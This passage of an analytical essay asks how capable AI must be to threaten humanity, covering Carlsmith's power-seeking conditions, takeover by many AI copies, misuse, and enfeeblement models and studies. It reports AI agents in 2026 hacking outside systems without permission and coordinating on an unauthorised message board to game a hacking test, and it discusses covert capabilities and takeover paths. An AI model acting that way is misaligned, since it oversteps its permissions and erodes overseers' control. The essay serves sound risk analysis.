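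Numbers may also matter less than Karnofsky suggests. Colonial powers usually ruled people who far outnumbered them. A hundred million copies of an AI with no money and no access to important systems might achieve less than a thousand copies that already ran a country's air defences.

### Carlsmith's conditions

Joe Carlsmith describes dangerous AI without asking whether it is smarter than people overall. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns systems with three properties:

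- Advanced capability: they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring significant power when done very well, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or military, business and political strategy.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model shows, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

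A chess engine doesn't qualify, because winning at chess brings little power and the engine doesn't model the world beyond the board. A program that predicts protein shapes doesn't qualify either, because although it is superhuman at a scientific task, it doesn't make plans. An AI campaign manager that outdid every human strategist could qualify even if it were very bad at physics, as long as it planned ahead and modeled what it could do with political power.

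Like Karnofsky's standard, this one doesn't require superintelligence. It is stricter than his in requiring superhuman ability at something important, but looser in allowing the system to be worse than most people at many jobs.

Carlsmith then estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 through power-seeking AI of this kind. He gave each step a rough probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

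| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% |
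| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, which Carlsmith called "highly-unstable" and later raised to more than 10%. If the first step were certain, the original total would rise only to about 8%, so most of his doubt was about what would happen after somebody built such systems. The fifth step depends most on how far their abilities exceed people's. A system that excelled at all the listed tasks would be much harder to stop than one that excelled only at persuasion, though even the latter might do great damage before people contained it.

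### Would an army of equals be superintelligent?

A group of AI systems might excel at all those tasks even if no single member did. Karnofsky's copies might then form what Bostrom called a collective superintelligence, but size alone would not be enough. China has more than 150 times as many people as Switzerland, yet people don't consider it superintelligent by comparison. A large group also has to divide problems well and combine the answers, and the copies might or might not be good at that.

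If many copies of a human-level AI working together counted as a superintelligence, the dispute over whether a takeover requires superintelligence would partly be about how to define the word. That definition would weaken the sceptics' case more than their opponents'. Sceptics mostly argue that nobody knows how to make a single machine vastly smarter than people, but once human-level AI existed, a collective might need only more computers and better organisation. A company that tested one copy and found it no better than a skilled employee would learn little about the danger from a million copies working together.

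Winning wouldn't by itself make an AI force superintelligent. If it did, the claim that a takeover requires superintelligence would be true by definition and useless for prediction. Some takeovers depend mostly on position. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard murdered Pertinax, the Roman emperor they were supposed to protect, and auctioned his throne. They didn't have to outthink the rest of the empire, because they were armed and already inside the palace. AI systems that ran a country's weapons could be in a similar position.

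Didius Julianus, who bought the Roman throne, kept it for nine weeks, until a rival general marched on Rome. An existential catastrophe requires a permanent loss of control, which is harder to bring about than a coup. Human-level AI systems would face billions of people of similar intelligence who could study the systems' weaknesses. To stay in control, the systems might have to kill or disarm most of those people quickly, or use their time in power to build something smarter, in which case superintelligence might be needed to make the takeover permanent, though not to carry it out.

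### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. In June, one of them hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The company took months to disclose the breach, and the delay infuriated officials (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

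METR's investigation found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Early accounts had described one or two. About 1,200 agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to get past a hacking test.

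Cotra, whose figures Karnofsky had used, was one of the investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one people get. Many AI safety researchers agree that the main failure was in alignment, and expect such incidents to do more damage as agents become more capable and learn to reason covertly.

Many security professionals, like LeCun, blame poor engineering instead. Companies have an interest in this explanation, because a faulty setting sounds easier to fix than a misaligned model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's complaint about Anthropic's letter telling Congress that intrusions by its model Claude were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the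 matter better.

Both explanations can be true. If a zoo leaves a cage open and a tiger attacks a visitor, the zoo is to blame and the tiger is still dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a middle position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They think known precautions would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that developers will need better ones as agents improve. They also admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

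The attack is some evidence for Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems could coordinate, since more than a thousand agents did so without permission. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds to Carlsmith's list the condition that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Agents that tried to find out how their test was graded must have had some of this knowledge. But they were trying to get a better result on a test, and nothing suggests that they planned to take control of anything else. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the agents were bad at hiding their traces. They see this as a sign that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly harmless. That is reassuring only if people fix the problem before agents learn to hide such behaviour.

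### Limited capabilities

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

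If the risk is low because models' capabilities are limited, it should grow as models improve, unless safeguards and alignment improve too. This supports the view that capability is the deciding factor, but it does not show how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous. The models of July 2026 were worse than skilled people at much ordinary work, so the dangerous level could be somewhat below human ability, equal to it or far above it.

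The capability that matters most here is also narrower than general intelligence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The company says it could be wrong if the models are better at this than it believes, or if their abilities change suddenly as they grow.

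People can secretly do harm without being smarter than everyone around them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than 20 years before his colleagues arrested him in 2001. One spy cannot take over a country, but thousands of copies of an AI no smarter than Hanssen would be a much greater danger if they were placed in companies, ministries and armies and all worked for the same side.

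## Could people use particular AI capabilities to destroy or dominate humanity?

Those copies could also work for a human side. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) broadly divides experts' fears between people losing control of AI and people turning it into a weapon. In the second case, the AI does what its users ask, and the danger comes from their requests. If a few people could end humanity with a system that was brilliant at one dangerous task and ordinary at everything else, an existential catastrophe would not require superintelligence.

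### The vulnerable world

Bostrom is best known for warning about superintelligence, but he has also described how a technology with no intelligence at all could bring down civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

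Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this in 1933, when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Some student would eventually have worked out the method, and a few of the people who learned it would have used it.

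Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law or cooperate to solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

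The danger depends on how many people have both the will and the means to end civilisation. Suppose that 1,000 people would do it if they could, and that one person in 10,000 has the skills and equipment. If will and means are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1, and the chance that at least one exists is about 10%. If AI gives the means to one person in 100, the expected number rises to 10 and the chance to more than 99.99%. AI could do this by making today's experts' skills common, even if it were no cleverer than those experts.

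At present, people bent on destruction are probably less likely than others to have the means, because they seldom get through ten years of scientific training and work among colleagues without anyone noticing. This makes today's world safer than a calculation that treats will and means as independent suggests. An AI tutor that replaced the training would remove this protection.

States with ordinary motives could do as much damage as fanatics. During the Cold War, each superpower had missile submarines that could survive a surprise attack and strike back, so neither had much to gain by attacking first. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track. Leaders who feared a first strike might then launch one. An AI system that found submarines in sonar recordings could create this danger even if it lacked more general abilities, such as holding a conversation.

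However, Bostrom's definition of civilisational devastation includes events less severe than existential catastrophe. It covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Losing 15% of today's population would be the worst disaster in history, but it would leave about as many people as there were in 2011. So someone could accept Bostrom's hypothesis and still doubt that misuse threatens humanity's survival.

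### Whoever holds the power

The vulnerable world hypothesis is about technology in general. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) applies it to superintelligence. He assumes that somebody has built superintelligence and argues that it would speed up the search for a "recipe for ruin", meaning a cheap and easy technology that could kill nearly everyone. Developers could not simply leave out the dangerous knowledge, because the same deep understanding can be used for good or harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also contributed to nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks the fundamental issue is the power that superintelligence makes available, whether it is used by people or by machines that have escaped their control.

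He thinks the usual focus on rogue machines has misled sceptics. People are used to technology that someone controls, so they find a machine takeover hard to believe, and then they dismiss existential risk altogether. In his speech in Seoul, for example, LeCun argued that an AI could not suddenly appear and rule humanity. Even if he is right, a government or a cult might still do terrible things with an AI that obeyed it.

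Nielsen stresses that he is not predicting misuse instead of rogue AI. His argument therefore undermines the thesis about superior intelligence less than it first appears to. It doesn't require the machine to turn against people, but it still depends on the assumption that great intelligence brings great power. He even objects to proposals to enhance human brains so that people can keep up with AI, because cleverer people would find recipes for ruin too.

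Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that some people do want to end the world. This Japanese cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained in science. After its leaders failed to win political power in 1990, they tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted, and their chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people. The cult had money, followers and the will to kill millions. The main thing it lacked was competence, which a superintelligent adviser would supply.

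Nielsen's favourite of the sceptics' replies is that society deals with dangers as they arise. Governments can control laboratory equipment and police can watch suspects, with AI to help them. He accepts that this works for most technologies but fears that some discoveries will come too suddenly for society to respond. Even experts can fail to foresee a discovery, as when Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

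One of Nielsen's examples counts partly against him. Scientists had been trying to create mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that immune systems might fail to recognise. In 2024 many of them published a warning and gave up the work. They saw the danger before anyone had made the organism, and they could stop the work because few others had the skills to continue it. Their restraint would protect people much less if anyone with a capable AI could pick up where they left off.

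No one knows whether a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen mentions a long exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects, who thinks it extremely unlikely that one exists, and neither could prove the other wrong.

### How hard is extinction?

A team at RAND, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, took on a narrower question. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team's Michael Vermeer explains that they tried to disprove their own hypothesis, that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, only whether it could. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusions on three scenarios:

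| Scenario | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way | People are too numerous and too widely spread |
| Engineered disease | The team could not rule it out, or say whether it was likely | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate climate change | Yes, though AI's part in it is unclear | Production on an industrial scale, hidden from the rest of the world |

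Vermeer writes that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and he thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. To leave only 4,000, an attack would have to kill all but one person in two million. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, and the third scenario depends on much more potent gases.

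The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes that none of the three scenarios could cause extinction by accident, but warns that an attacker might combine methods and that survivors of one catastrophe would be less able to withstand the next.

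RAND's list of requirements is for an AI attacker, and it changes if the attackers are people who use AI as a tool. People supply the objective themselves. They can also act physically, and may already have access to a laboratory or a command post. But the last requirement becomes harder to meet, because human attackers would have to keep hunting for isolated survivors after the society that fed and equipped them had collapsed. An AI that could kill the remaining survivors for them would have to run its own power supply and machines without human help, which requires far more than one dangerous capability. Misuse therefore makes it easier to start a catastrophe, but not much easier to cause extinction.

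### A skill that rose sharply

Hacking is the clearest real case of a single dangerous capability improving quickly. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It limited access to a few major technology companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software (IAPS, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*).

Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also took over a simulated company network from start to finish, which no earlier model had done. The institute thinks this 32-step job would take a person about 20 hours. However, nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The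 Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* that a newer version of Mythos later completed all the institute's attack simulations.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills a hacker needs, finding a flaw in a program and working out how to exploit it. At exploiting flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Its advantage at finding them was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 average, but Glasswing had paid for up to $100 million worth of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. When Mythos examined curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software,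 it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The wave of cyberattacks that some people expected had not come by late spring. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described a measured reaction among security professionals in May, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) found that results depended on how well people directed the models and checked their work. Restricted access may partly explain why the attacks had not come. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a warning, which Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took to mean that nobody could keep such capabilities from malicious users any longer.

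Developers may also find it hard to keep such skills out of the models themselves. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* calls Mythos a general-purpose language model, and attacking a program takes much the same understanding of code and ability to plan as writing one. If the two skills cannot be separated, a model that is good enough at programming will also be good at attacking programs. People who fear misuse would then have the same reason as people who fear takeover to worry about rising general intelligence.

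In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip reports guesses that hacking could cause as much as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year, so Bostrom's threshold of losing half of it for ten years is about $550 trillion. A loss of $500 billion would be about a thousandth of that, and even Bostrom's threshold falls short of an existential catastrophe. Hacking alone is very unlikely to end humanity. It could matter more as a step towards something else, for instance if thieves stole a powerful AI model and retrained it to serve them.

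### Lasting power for a few

People who stole or built such a model might prefer ruling humanity to destroying it. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a reply to RAND from the Dutch group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million people, whereas RAND's scenarios require the death of practically everyone. The Observatory adds that whoever had control could cause extinction later, by any means and without hurry.

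The comparison shows how few resources a conquest can take, but outside armies ended the occupation of the Netherlands after only five years. A small group with AI would have to win control and keep it permanently.

Rulers have always needed other people's help to dominate a population. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had plenty of information and about one full-time employee for every 180 citizens. Yet when 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces stood aside because the state didn't have enough people who were willing to shoot. Within weeks, the Berlin Wall was open.

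Obedient AI could remove both limits. Watching the whole world at the Stasi's ratio would take about 44 million officers, far more than any dictator could recruit and trust, but far fewer than the 300 million AI copies that Karnofsky imagined. If machines also did the work of soldiers and police, nobody in the chain of command could refuse an order. A human dictator would still die, but could leave instructions for the machines to keep enforcing.

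*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes two groups who might use AI to destroy or dominate humanity. Ordinary users could trick a system into helping them. Its designers have more power over it because they can retrain it to serve any goal they like, and a government could force them to do so. The paper assumes an AI that outperforms people at virtually every kind of intellectual work, and argues that if such an AI could overpower humanity by itself, the people who controlled it could too.

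The new rulers might create a future that others consider terrible, even if they aren't cruel. Grace and Young note that a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian might agree on most policies today, but that each might see the future the others would create with unlimited power as a terrible loss. They also give two replies to this argument: people's values might turn out to be similar after enough reflection, and the argument applies to anything that gives people more power. The second reply is weaker if AI concentrates power in a few hands, because people can still object when a technology empowers everyone.

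Rival countries are the main obstacle to dominating humanity with AI. A group that controlled one country's AI would face other countries with their own AI, and perhaps nuclear weapons. It could dominate the world only if it had a decisive lead or captured institutions that already governed the world. Bostrom thinks that protection against the worst inventions might require universal surveillance and effective world government, but these would also give whoever captured them the means to dominate everyone else. He concedes that if a pernicious ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

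### Does better alignment make misuse easier?

Some argue that progress on alignment lowers the risk of AI takeover but raises the risk of misuse, because would-be rulers would get little use out of an AI that ignored them. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that this trade-off follows from the meaning of "alignment", since a fully aligned AI by definition tries to do whatever its operators want.

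Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject the argument from definition. An AI is aligned with some group, and its users can turn it against anyone outside that group, unless the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally. The paper also distinguishes static alignment, where the AI's goals match people's goals at one moment but may drift apart later, from dynamic alignment, where the AI follows people's goals as they change. Dynamic alignment protects better against takeover, but it also suits a conspirator, who needs an AI that will keep following a long plan as the plan is revised.

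In practice, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the trade-off is plausible. Training a language model on people's ratings makes it more helpful and easier to direct. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove them cheaply. An AI that chose to resist misuse would be safer in this respect. But developers also want a system that accepts correction, and if they can change its goals, a usurper may be able to change them too.

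A trade-off between two risks does not mean that alignment leaves the total unchanged. Suppose that a misaligned AI has a 20% chance of taking over, and that research cuts the chance of misalignment from 50% to 10%. These numbers are again toys:

| Chance of catastrophic misuse if the AI is aligned | Stage | Takeover risk | Misuse risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Before the research | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
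| 5% | After the research | 2% | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| 30% | Before the research | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| 30% | After the research | 2% | 27% | 29% |

Misuse risk rises in both cases, but total risk rises only in the second, where an obedient AI is more dangerous than a disobedient one. The dispute is therefore about whether people who control such an AI would rule worse than the AI itself. Both dangers could also exist at once, if alignment were just good enough to make an AI useful to criminals but not good enough to stop it from taking over.

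### How clever must the tool be?

People could misuse an AI whatever its goals, but the threat may still depend on how intelligent it is. For destruction, this depends largely on whether the AI spreads knowledge that experts already have or discovers something new.

Spreading knowledge takes no more than human-level ability. Early evidence on whether AI helps people plan biological attacks was mixed. Two trials cited by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung found no significant difference between the plans of groups with a language model and those of groups with only the internet, though later tests by AI companies found signs that models did help. In September 2025, Chin wrote in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that there were still no credible claims of an AI suggesting a previously unknown route to a biological weapon. Given how much AI discovered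 in mathematics the following year, that is weak evidence about what future models will find. But as long as AI only spreads what experts already know, the likely result is mass death that most of humanity would survive.

A true recipe for ruin would probably have to be new, since nobody knows of one today. Inventing it might take a superintelligence, as Nielsen assumes, but a narrow AI system might also be enough. AlphaFold, for example, was superhuman at one scientific task and could do nothing else. People could do the rest of the work that an attack required, though they would still have to test the discovery, and experiments take time.

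People might also draw the black ball without any AI. Suppose each decade of research at today's pace has a 2% chance of drawing it. Over a century, the chance is about 18%. If AI compressed that research into ten years, the chance would still be 18%, but the world would have a tenth of the time to prepare its defences. An AI could speed up research this way by doing the same kind of work as people, only faster. By Bostrom's definition, a system that did so in every field would be a speed superintelligence, so the most alarming version of the destruction argument involves superior intelligence after all.

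Domination depends less on AI surpassing human intelligence than destruction does. A permanent worldwide regime might need AI far better than its rivals', but taking over a single state would not. Would-be dictators usually have clever advisers but too few people who will carry out any order, and an AI no smarter than the average police officer could fill that role.

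## Could people become unable to manage without machines?

An obedient AI with no goals of its own and no malicious users could still endanger people if they came to depend on it to survive. This would happen if people kept choosing the easier way of doing things until nobody remembered the harder one. This loss of ability is called enfeeblement, and it would become deadly if the machines stopped working.

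### From Forster to Russell

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. They give up the respirators that would let them visit the surface, because they see no reason to go. Each worker knows one small part of the Machine, and the people who understood the whole have died, though they left full directions. When the music develops a fault and the bath water starts to stink, people complain and then get used to it. Then the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, needs repair itself. Eventually communications, light and air fail, and the inhabitants die. Humanity survives only because a few outcasts have been living on the surface.

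In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage imagines machines that can do everything better than people. People would let the machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until running society became too complex for human minds. By then, turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski doubted that people would hand over power on purpose or that machines would seize it. Joy thought Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people, was criminally insane, but saw some merit in his reasoning.

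Stuart Russell called this danger "enfeeblement" in *Human Compatible* (2019). He feared that people would gradually lose the knowledge they need to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines" (quoted in Rousse, 2026, *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*). His remedy was a culture that values autonomy and ability. Rousse thinks people would also lose the capacity to care about anything, which he considers more important than knowledge, because they would have no occasion to practise commitment if machines settled every choice. That could happen even if the machines never broke down, so it is a different worry from being unable to survive without them.

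Kaczynski and Forster disagree about how intelligent machines must be before people become unable to manage without them. Kaczynski's argument starts with machines that do everything better than people, while Forster's Machine shows no sign of being more intelligent than people.

### How reliance could become a trap

A national power grid shows how the process might work:

1. Engineers let an AI system balance supply and demand, because it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes.
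2. The engineers get out of practice, and new recruits never learn to do the job by hand.
3. The company closes its manual control room, and suppliers stop making equipment that works without AI.
4. Switching the AI off would now black out the country, so nobody dares to do it, even when the system behaves oddly.
5. A fault, a cyberattack or a hostile AI brings the system down, and nobody can run the grid without it.

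In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) stress that each decision to delegate to a machine may be sensible on its own. Competition pushes companies to automate, and people who have lost a skill become worse at recognising bad advice about it, so they rely on the machine even more. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, warns that workers who hand over their judgement become less able to step in when a system fails.

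The fourth step matters even if the AI never breaks down, because the obvious response to a misbehaving machine is to switch it off. Suppose the grid's operators suspect that an attacker controls the AI. If they are right, leaving it on would cost $1 trillion. If staff can take over by hand, switching it off costs $1 billion, which is worth it once the chance of an attack exceeds 0.1%. If nobody can take over, switching it off causes a blackout that costs $100 billion, which is worth it only if the chance exceeds 10%. A hostile system could therefore behave much more suspiciously before anyone had good reason to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues made a similar point about superintelligence, but dependence would protect a much less capable system in the same way.

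### A model of lost skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to calculate when reliance on AI becomes a trap. Their model, published in March, follows two quantities over time. *H* is people's skill, from 0 for none to 1 for complete mastery, and *D* is the share of their work that they delegate to AI. The AI's own capability, *K*, is fixed:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

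d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they still do, at a rate set by *α*, and forget through disuse, at a rate set by *β*. Learning is slow when skill is near zero, because new skills build on old ones, and near mastery, because little remains to learn. The small number *ε* makes it possible for people with no skill to start learning again. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (*γ*) and when others are delegating too (*δ*). *D̄* is the average share of tasks people delegate.

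Take people with a skill of 0.8 and the paper's baseline values, *α* = 0.05, *β* = 0.03 and *ε* = 0.01. The first equation gives these changes in skill per step of time:

| Share of work delegated | Gain from practice | Loss from disuse | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.007 | 0.002 | +0.005 |
| 25% | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.004 | 0.012 | −0.008 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.022 | −0.021 |

People who delegate a tenth of their work keep improving, but those who delegate more than about a quarter get worse. Suppose everyone delegates 10% at first to an AI with capability *K* = 0.9, and *γ* and *δ* are both 0.5, as in the paper. Delegation then grows by 0.0045 per step because the AI is better and by another 0.0045 because of social pressure. With these settings, it grows whenever *K* plus delegation *D* is greater than human skill *H*. *K* + *D* starts at 1, and skill cannot exceed 1,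 so delegation never falls. Skill rises for a while and then declines. Once it is near zero, the AI is better at everything and nobody has a reason to practise, so people stay dependent.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation. When *K* was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, at 0.16 when *K* was 0.90, and at about 0.05 when *K* was 0.95. Skill fell most steeply near a *K* of 0.85, though changing other settings moved that point to between about 0.82 and 0.92. A *K* of 1 means the AI matches human experts, so the AI in this model never surpasses them. If the model is right, an AI somewhat worse than an expert could make people dependent on it.

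There are good reasons to doubt the threshold. Without random variation, a fully skilled population that delegates nothing would stay that way for any *K* below 1. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and say that current evidence supports only their rates of forgetting. In their largest test, they fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. This tested the first equation but not the second, which describes how delegation leads to more delegation.

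The estimates of *K* and *β* are also shaky. To measure *K*, the paper divides an AI's exam scores by those of human experts, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023. By that measure the world crossed the threshold years ago, but exam scores are weak evidence of whether an AI can do a whole job, as Epoch AI found when it tested models on its staff's work. To estimate *β* for pilots, the paper treats a 38% failure rate on some cockpit tasks as a 38% loss of skill, even though a pilot who narrowly fails a test she used to pass has not lost all her skill.

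### Is the loss irreversible?

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They calculate that people with no skill and no AI would need about 2,000 steps to reach a skill of 0.5. Their own equation gives a much shorter time:

*t* = ln[0.51 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01)] ÷ (0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92 steps

The figure of 2,000 seems to be calculated as if learning never sped up, but in the model each gain in skill makes the next one faster. In another test in the same paper, recovery takes about 78 steps. With everything delegated, skill would take about 92 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.05, so relearning is not drastically slower than forgetting.

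People in this model remain dependent because they have no reason to stop delegating while the AI works. If it disappeared, they would start to relearn, and whether they survived would depend on how long that took. That time can't be determined from the model, which doesn't fix the length of a step. If a step is a week, 92 steps would take about 21 months, while the world usually has only a few months' supply of grain in store.

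Regular practice would reduce the danger. With *K* at 0.9, keeping 20% of tasks free of AI, or about one working day a week, raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, the paper's headline gain of 92%. But the simulated people started at about 0.8, so they still lost more than 60% of their skill. They stayed above 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience, only when they kept 40% of tasks free of AI.

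Frequent failures of the AI had a similar effect. When it was unavailable a quarter of the time, people ended with 2.7 times as much skill as when it never failed. So the most reliable AI would leave people least prepared to do without it. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already partly addresses this problem by advising airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often.

### What the experiments found

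In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether even brief use of AI affects how people work afterwards. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant, GPT-5, which already had the answers. After 5 to 12 problems, they removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The table gives the effect size as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference in problems solved divided by the typical spread between people.

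| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, control group | Effect size | Skipped, AI group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, better design | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% and 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% and 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but not from the AI group, where the assistant could answer for them. The second experiment screened everyone beforehand without AI. Its effect on problems solved was less than half as large, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

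In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have differed from the others to begin with.

I doubt these people lost a skill in 15 minutes. The control group had more practice because it had just worked through the earlier problems unaided. Pay also didn't depend on correct answers, so the results partly measure how hard people were willing to try.

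A study of doctors gives better evidence of a skill fading. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. However, the study was observational, and the doctors did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so haste or tiredness may explain some of the fall.

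AI can also stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, an effect size of about 0.74. The AI users did not finish the tasks significantly faster. For a whole society, this may be the more serious problem, since new people will have to replace today's experts when they retire.

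How people use AI seems to matter a great deal. Park and colleagues cite a trial in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without it, while students whose version gave hints instead of answers did not show this decline.

### From people to civilisations

None of these studies shows what decades of reliance would do. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterward, and don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. The colonoscopy study covered months, and the doctors still found most of what they would have found before.

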